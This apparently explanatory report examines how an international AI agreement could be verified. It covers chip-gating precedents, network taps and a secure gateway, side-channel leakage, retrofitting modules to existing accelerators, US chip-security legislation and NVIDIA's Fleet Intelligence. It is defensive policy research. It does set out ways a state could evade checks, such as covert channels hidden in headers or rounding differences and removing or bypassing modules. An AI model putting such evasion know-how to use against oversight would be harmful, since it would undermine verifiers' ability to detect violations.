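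A state acting covertly would have to hide those technicians and 16,000 altered machines from inspectors who choose at random what to examine. Console makers use a weaker version of this check when they ban modified consoles from their online services. Against such a state, even a lock that a skilled technician could open in a day may be strong enough if opening it leaves a trace.

The first compulsory immobilizers lasted about ten years before the public learned of a break, and the Xbox One lasted more than twelve. New accelerators remain useful for the most advanced AI development for only roughly three or four years, but these records may be a poor guide to how long a lock on them would hold. A hobbyist who defeats a console usually wants recognition, whereas a state would keep its method secret until it needed it. AI models are also making it quicker to find flaws, so a lock designed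 today may not last as long as one from 2013.

A state could also use accelerators that have no lock, as some Dutch thieves switched to older cars that had no immobilizer. The Dutch problem shrank as drivers scrapped those cars, but a state that makes its own chips can keep adding unlocked accelerators.

| Precedent | What happened | What an accelerator and its module need |
|---|---|---|
| Software dongles | People altered the program to ignore the dongle's answer | A check that the operator can't alter and that controls an essential function |
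| Nintendo's 10NES | A rival reproduced a secret that was the same in every cartridge | A different key for each pair, and security that doesn't depend on a secret design |
| NVIDIA's mining limit | NVIDIA released a driver without the limit, and miners learned to avoid detection | Approval of new firmware by several parties, and a way to stop the chip that doesn't depend on recognising its work |
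| DST40 car keys | Researchers could try every possible key | A public, well-tested algorithm with a key of at least 128 bits |
| Megamos Crypto car keys | The cipher and the way the transponder updated its key had flaws, and some carmakers chose weak keys | The same kind of algorithm, a secure way to change keys, and random keys that both states check at enrolment |
| Keyless entry | Thieves relayed genuine answers from a distance | Precisely timed replies, or a sealed boundary around both devices |
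| Compulsory immobilizers | Theft fell by about 40 percent, but professionals later reprogrammed cars to start without the original key | Joint control of re-pairing, and as few accelerators without modules as possible |
| Original Xbox | A secret key crossed the circuit board unencrypted | Secret keys that never leave the chip unencrypted |
| Xbox One | The check on the die held for 12 years, then failed in code that nobody could replace | A very small permanent check, repeated in several independent places, that an attacker has to defeat separately on every chip |

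## Watching the cables and the building instead of gating the chip

An accelerator gate has to withstand an opponent who owns the machine, so some researchers think a treaty shouldn't depend on gates. They would leave the accelerators unmodified, record the data that enters and leaves, and guard the building so that nobody can bypass the recording equipment. This wouldn't stop a state from running a forbidden computation, but the state would probably get caught.

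The fullest account of this position is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

### The case against a chip that both sides trust

Cankaya doubts that two rival states can soon come to trust the same complex chip. Researchers have shown that a factory can plant a flaw by changing only the impurities in some transistors, which adds no circuits and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. For three decades, other researchers have tried to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in such systems.

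This argument is strongest against complicated chips. A circuit that only checks signatures is far simpler, and the flexHEG reports already suggest using two processors in series, one from each bloc. Cankaya proposes a similar remedy in which each state trusts only its own chips, and the two states' chips check each other's output. The main difference is that Cankaya's remedy doesn't require altering the accelerator or waiting for a new generation. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, of the cost of the monitored hardware.

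The position also assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden. Cankaya cites a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose 20 times its expected gain by being caught, a detection chance just above 5 percent would deter it. The state also has to evade every check each time it cheats, because the verifier needs only one detection.

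A state can practice on a replica of the equipment until its attack works reliably. If inspectors find something wrong, the state can blame a malfunction, so the parties would have to test the system for common faults and agree in advance how to investigate an anomaly.

### Recording everything and rechecking a sample

A network tap copies the data on a cable, usually without disturbing it. Stock exchanges use taps to keep records for regulators, and Deutsche Börse has installed 60 in Frankfurt. Unlike an interlock, a tap can't block the traffic it copies.

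Cankaya would divide a data center into pods of a few hundred accelerators and tap the links between each pod and everything outside it. A customer's request would leave a record as follows:

1. The request enters the pod and the answer leaves it. The tap copies both, along with all other traffic on the link.
2. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets and sends the verifier only the hashes. It can't interpret the data, and its functions are fixed, so an attacker has little to exploit.
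3. The prover receives a copy of the hashes and recomputes them, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. It also stores the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover brings the matching data to an isolated auditing cluster inside its own site.
5. At least three sets of computers examine the data. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. They check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and test whether it followed the rules.
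6. If they agree, the auditing cluster releases a very short result.

The prover can't change its records afterwards, because altered data would no longer match the hashes. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheating state has to fool future checks as well as current ones.

Repeating the computation takes powerful accelerators, which the verifier may not trust. Cankaya proposes giving such an accelerator the inputs but not the answer that the prover reported, so that it can't fake a match. A small trusted device then compares the accelerator's result with the prover's answer.

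The results have to agree exactly, but rounding on AI hardware depends on details such as how many requests the accelerator processes at once. The prover would have to log these details. Cankaya has built an emulator that reproduces the rounding for a 4-billion-parameter model, but hasn't yet optimised it for speed.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the auditing cluster. They let the prover show it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 30 A100s could produce about 3,200 proofs a day. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't yet reproduce an accelerator's rounding exactly.

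All of this depends on monitoring the building. Guards, cameras and sensors would continuously watch who enters, which devices they touch, the cables to the taps and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would check a random sample of the simpler parts. The working paper leaves open how to install the taps securely, how to power them and where to put the verifier's own equipment.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) also proposes tamper-evident cameras and controlled access, but combines them with attestation from the chips. The attestation would give a more direct view of the computation, but would require trusting the companies that made the chips.

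### The Secure Gateway Device

A prover could hide forbidden results inside permitted traffic. For instance, the computer that opens a connection can choose the connection's port number. If it chose between two numbers to send a secret 0 or 1, and opened 1,000 connections a second, it could send about 10 MB a day.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway to remove such messages and record the rest of the traffic. They presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The gateway would sit between the data center's internal network and the outside world and handle outgoing data in this order:

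1. *Generating random numbers together.* The prover's device and the verifier's device each commit to a list of random bits before seeing the other's. They then reveal both lists and combine them, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the prover's bits are 0110 and the verifier's are 1010, the result is 1100. Neither party can steer the result, provided its own bits are secret until both have committed.
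2. *Rewriting the headers.* A packet's header contains its addresses and other delivery information. The gateway replaces port numbers and other freely chosen values with the shared random numbers, and sets unused bytes to zero. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right computer.
3. *Fixing the timing.* The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
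4. *Hashing the contents.* A processor that the verifier relies on hashes the contents of each group of packets.
5. *Sending the hashes.* The hashes pass through a device controlled by the prover, which fixes their timing too. This keeps the verifier's processor from leaking the prover's secrets.

Optical splitters let each party check the other's devices. The simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together so that light from one cable enters two. It contains no electronics, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. The prover uses a splitter to see every hash the verifier receives. The verifier can compare the hashes its processor sent with those the prover passed on.

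The hashes could still reveal secrets if each covered too little data. A language model typically has about 200,000 possible tokens, so a verifier could hash every one in advance and identify any token that was hashed alone. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing perhaps 100 packets together.

The prover also has to store the original data. For 100,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the estimated upper limit is 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to hold that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

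Checking the records takes little work. If the prover has misreported 0.1 percent of them, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, by the formula used for inspecting enclosures. For 100,000 accelerators, 0.1 percent of a year's work is about 876,000 accelerator-hours, or 4 percent of the Llama 3 run. But if a state misused an approved model for one request in a billion, the same 3,200 challenges would almost certainly not detect it.

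Nobody has yet built and tested the whole gateway. A software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have used a programmable switch to remove hidden messages from headers at that speed, and commercial chips can hash data even faster. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

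### Six layers of verification

The survey *Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the available methods into six largely independent layers.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Signed records of the accelerator's work | The verifier may not trust the chip's designer or manufacturer |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, servers or sites | Taps close to the chip need redesigned hardware |
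| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | They give only a rough idea of how much computation took place |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | A state may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from employees | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

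The working paper and the gateway belong mainly to the network-tap layer, where the survey also puts flexHEG modules. Kimpson's supply-current detector belongs with the analog sensors.

A verification layer has to do four jobs: confirm that declared work happened as described, test whether that work followed the rules, find undeclared work in known data centers, and find hidden data centers. A cheating state will exploit whichever job the verifier does worst. The gateway supplies evidence for the first three but cannot find hidden data centers.

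It also provides only indirect evidence of undeclared work, because it records just what crosses the boundary. A forbidden model could run inside without sending its results out. To make this harder, Cankaya suggests comparing the declared work with the pod's capacity and testing its memory. The verifier would fill the free memory with random data, then request pieces at unpredictable times. A server can read its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server adds 1 to 2 microseconds. Nobody appears to have shown that a probe on the network can reliably detect that delay.

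Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the edge of a data center would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price. Taps closer to the accelerators would reveal more, but they would have to handle much more data. At 100 gigabytes per second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so internal taps would probably have to record random samples.

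Another option is to limit the bandwidth of the links without analysing the data they carry. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from inference, and describes a prototype by the company Amodo that limits the bandwidth of a single tray. This is simpler than a tap, but it can't show which model an accelerator is running or for what purpose.

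### Leaks around and through the taps

Data can also leave by routes that have no tap. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (May 2026) surveys these routes. In one experiment, ordinary computer memory gave off radio signals that carried 100 kilobits per second through 15 cm of concrete. In another, ultrasound carried more than 17 megabits per second through 6 cm of steel. Power cables and cooling water can carry signals too.

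MIRI doesn't try to block them completely. Its target is a few kilobits per second, at which a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years to leak out. The maximum rate of a channel is

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the range of frequencies available, *S* the strength of the signal and *N* the strength of the noise. To hold a channel one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

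The proposed defences reduce *S* and increase *N*. A sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks weakens radio signals, and filters weaken signals on power cables. Transmitters inside the enclosure add unpredictable noise. The verifier knows this noise and can subtract it from its sensor readings, so it can still detect a hidden signal. Cooling water falls through air in a transparent tank, which breaks the path for sound. Inspectors look for hidden transmitters and take some machines apart.

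MIRI estimates the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price. The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, and destroying ten racks to search them would cost about $40 million. It is based on three weeks of research, and the design still needs a prototype.

A limit on each enclosure may also be too weak for a large site. At 576 accelerators per enclosure, a site with 100,000 accelerators would need 174 enclosures. If each enclosure leaked 5 kilobits per second and someone in the building could collect all the leaked data, the 70-billion-parameter model would leak out in about a week. The building's outer wall would therefore have to block signals as well.

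The largest known leak is through the gateway itself. Unless the auditors can reproduce a model's output exactly, the prover can hide information in small differences that look like rounding errors. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at 0.1 bits per token. On 200,000 accelerators that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, with every accelerator serving customers at full speed and the prover controlling all the outputs. Exact reproduction would stop most of the leak, so it is perhaps the most important unsolved problem in the scheme.

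The gateway also does little to limit secret messages going in, because customers' requests can contain almost anything.

### A state that stops hiding

The most serious objection is that a state can expel the guards, disconnect the taps and still have working accelerators. If it has 100,000 H100s, it can repeat the Llama 3 training run in less than nine days. With gates and daily licences, the same accelerators could do only about a ninth of that work before they stopped, as long as the gates worked.

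*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats enforcement as separate from verification. Once verification reveals a violation, other states can impose sanctions or export controls, withdraw from the agreement themselves, or even attack. The threat of these responses may be enough to keep a state in the agreement. If a state did leave, the others would know almost immediately because the hashes would stop arriving. One of the main objections to gates is that a rival could use them for sabotage, and taps avoid it because they can't disable an accelerator. The gateway could interrupt a data center's connection to its customers, but the accelerators would keep working.

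Undeclared sites are another gap, since a state could keep 16,000 accelerators in a building where nobody has installed a tap. Gating has an advantage here because gated accelerators would stop once their licences ran out. But the state could hide accelerators made without gates, so both approaches require inspectors to track chips from the factory and look for hidden data centers.

Taps and guards are therefore enough for an agreement whose members want to remain in it, and in which a state caught breaking the rules gains little before others respond. Such an agreement could require states to report large training runs, deploy only approved models or avoid certain large-scale uses of AI. Taps and guards would also suit a first agreement meant to build confidence, because they don't have to wait for new chips.

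Watching the cables and the building isn't enough for an agreement to pause AI development for a long time if the states keep large stocks of accelerators and a few weeks' lead could be decisive. Such an agreement would need accelerators that stop working when a state leaves, or would have to put them where that state couldn't reach them.

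## Fitting modules to accelerators already installed

New accelerators with a built-in check would do little to restrain a state that left an agreement next year, because it would use the accelerators it already has. To cover those, engineers would have to add modules to machines already in service.

Many accelerators are already installed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It often measures computing stock in H100-equivalents. If it did so here, there are fewer than 20.2 million physical devices, because a newer accelerator counts as several H100s.

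Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. An Epoch AI project that covered only large sites located the buildings that house about 15 percent of the total. Even with a complete list of addresses, pairing 20.2 million accelerators with modules at five minutes each would take about 880 crews a year, so a treaty body would have to start with the largest sites.

### Where the module can go

Petrie and Aarne discuss several places where an outside developer could attach a module to an existing machine. The easiest is a spare expansion slot, but an unmodified accelerator keeps running when a card is removed from that slot.

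The tray's management controller is a more useful position for the module. In an NVL72 rack, the controller sits on a plug-in card based on the industry-standard Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). NVIDIA's version is 10 percent smaller than the standard but has the same electrical connections. The card already receives power readings, can switch the tray's main power, and might be able to read the accelerators' memory. It has very little effect on training speed, so replacing it is less likely to disrupt the operator's work.

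A module in the network card could monitor the work better, because traffic between racks passes through the card. But each tray has four of these cards, and the replacements have to work with the operator's network software.

| Attachment point | Data access | Ease of fitting | Can it stop an unmodified accelerator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion slot | Samples of memory, which the operator may be able to falsify | Easiest, if a slot is free | No |
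| Management module (DC-SCM) | Power readings, and perhaps samples of memory | Fairly easy, with one card per tray | Yes, by switching off the tray, until the operator puts the original card back |
| Network card | Traffic between racks, and samples of memory | Hard, with four fast cards per tray | No, but it can cut the accelerator off from other racks until the operator puts the original card back |
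| Tray enclosure | Only what its own sensors measure | Hard, because power, coolant and data all have to cross the wall | Only if opening it damages the chip |

Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card. They suggest using a less disruptive component and accepting weaker security if developers can't expect much help from chip makers and data centers. In that case, a replacement management module inside a sealed tray is a sensible combination. The module can switch off the power, and the tray makes it harder to put the original module back unnoticed.

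If the manufacturer signs firmware that requires a keyed reply, the reply can come from a module in any of the first three positions. The choice of position then depends mainly on what data the module needs.

### The retrofit step by step

The procedure assumes that both states have agreed to it and that the operator admits inspectors.

1. *Count and identify the accelerators.* The operator declares its sites. Inspectors then visit, count the chips and set up cameras, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as possible immediately. They compare serial numbers with sales records and ask each accelerator to sign a nonce. If the operator has put dummies in a rack, the dummies can't sign. If it has left out a whole site, the sales records will list more accelerators than the inspectors found.

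2. *Choose the attachment point.* Engineers fit a trial module to one tray of each hardware version. A poor fit will probably show up as failed starts, connection errors or slower training. False readings are harder to notice, so the inspectors should run a job whose details they know and compare it with the module's record.

3. *Obtain signed firmware, if the accelerator is to cooperate.* The manufacturer adds the check for the module, both states examine the code, and the operator installs it. An operator might keep the old version, or the manufacturer might secretly sign another version without the check. In both cases the firmware's hash will differ from the approved one, but only inspectors who ask for an attestation will find out.

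4. *Install the modules.* The operator's technicians do the work while inspectors watch. Someone could swap a module between its sealed box and the rack, which a broken seal or an unexpected serial number may reveal. Technicians can also damage a tray, so each one should run a standard job before and after the work.

5. *Pair each accelerator with its module.* Crossed cables could make a module record the accelerator next to its own. To check for this, inspectors run a short job on one accelerator at a time and see which module records it. An unmodified accelerator can't reject a substitute module, so in that case only the module checks its partner.

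6. *Seal the tray.* If the enclosure restricts the flow of coolant, the chips will run hotter. Badly fitted sensors will probably give false alarms in the first few days. A carelessly applied seal can later look like one that someone has opened, so inspectors photograph every seal on the day they apply it.

7. *Test by removing the module.* Inspectors open a random sample of trays, confirm that the tamper sensors respond, and take the modules out. They then have to put the original part back and try to start the accelerators again. A tray may stop simply because it has no management card at all, which would make a weak gate look like a strong one. If the accelerators start with the ordinary card, they don't depend on the module. Any enclosure designed to destroy its contents needs a separate test on a few accelerators that the states are prepared to lose.

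8. *Inspect.* Inspectors return at unpredictable times, choose trays at random and repeat the checks of seals, keys and firmware. Tampering may show up as a damaged seal, a missing report or an accelerator that no longer matches the register.

Steps 3 and 7 determine whether the retrofit can enforce an agreement. Without the firmware, an accelerator will fail the second half of the removal test no matter how carefully crews do the other steps.

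### Schedules and costs

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for integrated hardware combines one to four years to change the leading designs with 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to become obsolete. The first range is a rough guess because NVIDIA doesn't publish its design schedules, though some sources put a major change at three years from design to release. The second range has a firmer basis in Epoch AI's data on NVIDIA chips.

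The faster the stock of accelerators grows, the sooner older ones become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne cite growth in installed NVIDIA computing power of about 2.3 times a year. At that rate, today's accelerators would supply about 10 percent of the total after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9 years. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, reaching those shares would take about 5.5 and 8 years.

A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would therefore finish the transition between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. That range applies only to frontier development. Older accelerators could still run finished models or train smaller ones, and a state could combine many of them for a slower training run.

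Petrie and Aarne's estimate for an easy retrofit is lower, at two to four years, because it leaves out the chip's design cycle and the wait for older chips to become obsolete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a team could design and test one version of the retrofit in under two years, before fitting it to existing chips. If integration is hard, Petrie and Aarne expect deployment would have to wait for the accelerator designers to build the hardware in.

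These estimates date from 2024 and 2025, and a later overview of the field found no active flexHEG projects. A team that started now would finish between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030, missing Petrie and Aarne's target of 2027. If the world's stock of computing power kept growing at 2.3 times a year, today's accelerators would supply 19 percent of it at the end of 2028 and 4 percent at the end of 2030. A module designed only for today's trays would therefore miss most of the accelerators the team needed to cover.

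Petrie and Aarne put the development effort at $10 million to $100 million and divide it into four projects:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 |
| Studying existing network cards and designing the module's processor | 12 to 44 |
| Recording what the accelerators compute, in a form the module can verify | About 24 |
| Checking those records against the rules automatically | 4 for basic rules, and at least 10 more for advanced ones |

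The total is 42 to 92 person-years, or somewhat more. At $300,000 per person-year, that is about $13 million to $28 million, which would leave the rest of a larger budget for test chips, equipment and attempts to break the design. The last two projects are necessary only if the module has to evaluate the accelerator's computations. A module that only relays the parties' consent would take 14 to 54 person-years.

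Deploying the modules would cost far more than developing them. Petrie and Aarne think developers might accept a 5 percent increase in the cost of an accelerator to satisfy regulations. If fitting a module added that much to the cost of a $30,000 accelerator, or $1,500, fitting all 20.2 million accelerators would cost about $30 billion.

### A site with 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a site has 10,000 Blackwell accelerators in 2,500 trays, which fill 139 racks and draw about 17 MW. At $30,000 each, the accelerators are worth $300 million. Suppose also that the states already have a tested module that replaces the management card and costs $5,000, about as much as the 2024 flexHEG prototype. One module per tray would then cost $12.5 million, or 4 percent of the accelerators' value, not counting the enclosures or the inspectors.

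A crew takes two hours to fit, pair and seal each tray, so ten crews working 40 hours a week need about 12.5 weeks. If each accelerator is out of use for a full day, the operator loses 0.3 percent of a year's computing.

If NVIDIA helps, the accelerators also get firmware that needs a new licence from the module every hour, and the module needs the authority's approval every day. Petrie estimated that robust licensing firmware would take six months, and the factory could make the modules during that time. Without NVIDIA's help, the states rely on the module's power switch and the sealed tray.

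| Event | With the manufacturer's firmware | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes a module | The tray's four accelerators stop within an hour | The tray works again once it has an ordinary management card |
| The operator secretly frees 250 trays | It first has to defeat the firmware check or extract the modules' keys | It has to open 250 enclosures, and 29 random inspections have a 95 percent chance of finding one |
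| The state leaves openly | The site can do at most 250,000 accelerator-hours of work before it stops | 100 teams that each free one tray a day restore the whole site in 25 days |

The 250,000 accelerator-hours come from running all 10,000 accelerators for 25 hours, the longest a final licence can last. If the accelerators were only as fast as H100s, they could complete about 1 percent of the Llama 3 run in that time. Without the firmware, the restored site could repeat the whole run in 86 days at that speed, and probably sooner because Blackwell accelerators are faster. The firmware column assumes that the state's engineers can't quickly get around the start-up check, but nobody has tested the check against such an opponent.

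In both versions, the module can collect little information about what the accelerators compute, because the management card isn't on their data path. Modules in all 10,000 network cards could collect more. At the same price per module, they would cost $50 million, or 17 percent of the accelerators' value. That is close to the 20 percent that Petrie and Aarne consider acceptable only with strong support from top leadership.

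### The Chip Security Act

Whether the largest manufacturer would sign such firmware depends partly on US law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defines a chip security mechanism broadly, as one based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security. A 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee gives on-site audits and periodic certifications by a US-based company as examples. Under that wording, an exporter could comply without changing the accelerator.

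The amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives published in June 2026 covers accelerators that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so an accelerator that stays with its current owner would apparently need no retrofit. The bill's clause against requiring a kill switch also covers geofences, which disable chips outside a permitted area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, favours locating chips to within about 50 miles by timing a signal, which would need only a software update.

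The Semiconductor Industry Association's phrase "potentially infeasible" may not reflect what NVIDIA thinks. Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled NVIDIA's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. The company's representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. This is a supporter's memory of private conversations, but on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that some customers would have to use a location-checking tool, which suggests that it considers at least some tracking feasible.

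By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was still one of three chip bills the Senate might add to the defence bill.

Foster's other proposal is closer to a gate. In 2025 Foster told Reuters of plans for a bill that would stop chips from starting without a proper export licence. In November 2026 Foster promised stricter legislation in the new year, which would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and require that licence to be verified before the chip could connect. If the licence were checked only then, an accelerator already running could continue until its next restart. A rival state would also object to a licence that only the US government could grant. Still, a manufacturer that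 built this check would have most of the firmware that a jointly controlled module needs.

### What Fleet Intelligence can verify

NVIDIA announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. In November 2026, it made the tool compulsory for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. NVIDIA presents its wider compliance programme as a way to strengthen oversight of how customers buy, deploy and access its technology. The November announcement came in the week that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

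The tool checks the identity and location of GPUs (Le Monde Informatique, *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes it as software that uses measurements from the servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5 percent of Epoch AI's worldwide count. Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) calls the tracking "hardware-level" and adds that NVIDIA will send inspectors to customers' sites.

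None of this shows that Fleet Intelligence can disable an accelerator, and NVIDIA's 2025 statement against kill switches suggests the company probably did not intend it to. NVIDIA declined to tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling. The removal test would settle the question for a particular machine. If the accelerator keeps working after its operator deletes the software and blocks the machine's connection to NVIDIA, the tool can only report on the accelerator, not disable it.

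NVIDIA's service could still help with the first step of a retrofit by listing accelerators and their approximate locations. A rival state would want to check a sample in person, because NVIDIA runs the service and operators run the servers that supply its measurements.

### Smuggled accelerators

A smuggler won't invite inspectors in or install firmware that restricts the chip. Inspectors have to find a smuggled accelerator before they can fit a module to it, and their chance of finding it depends on how many accelerators are kept together.

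Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide them. In the test they cite, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s uses cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. They can't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

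They also estimate that about a million chips may remain unaccounted for after further tracing. That is more than 60 times the number used to train Llama 3, though one owner is unlikely to have them all. The states could try to reduce the unaccounted-for total by letting owners declare smuggled accelerators without punishment for a limited time. Inspectors should examine those accelerators more closely before enrolling them, since a previous holder may have altered them.

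Hidden accelerators limit what the modules can achieve. If a state might have 50,000 secret accelerators, gating its declared ones won't stop it from training a model that needs only 50,000. The parties would have to account for the secret accelerators when setting limits, or keep looking for them.

### When the manufacturer refuses to help

A manufacturer might refuse to cooperate for commercial reasons, or because its government forbids it to sign the firmware. Outside developers could still build an interlock, since they need to know little about the chip's internals. Petrie and Aarne consider retrofits especially important for countries that can't buy NVIDIA's newest accelerators. Those countries' own chips would also need modules.

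Without the manufacturer's help, though, the gates can only be outside the chip, and they work only while their enclosures are intact. The states could add guards and put the accelerators in fewer buildings. If they still couldn't verify what some accelerators were doing, Koopmanschap and Barten's proposed regime would switch those machines off and keep checking that they stayed off. These measures would fail once a state expelled the guards, so an agreement that has to survive a state's withdrawal would require dismantling the accelerators or moving them out of that state's reach.

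The problem is worse if only one side's manufacturer cooperates. Suppose NVIDIA signs the firmware for American accelerators and Huawei refuses to do so for Chinese ones. If the agreement collapsed, the American accelerators would stop within about a day, while China could keep its own running by opening the enclosures. Neither country would have much reason to accept that disadvantage, so they would probably have to require the firmware check on both sides or on neither, even if one manufacturer was ready years before the other.
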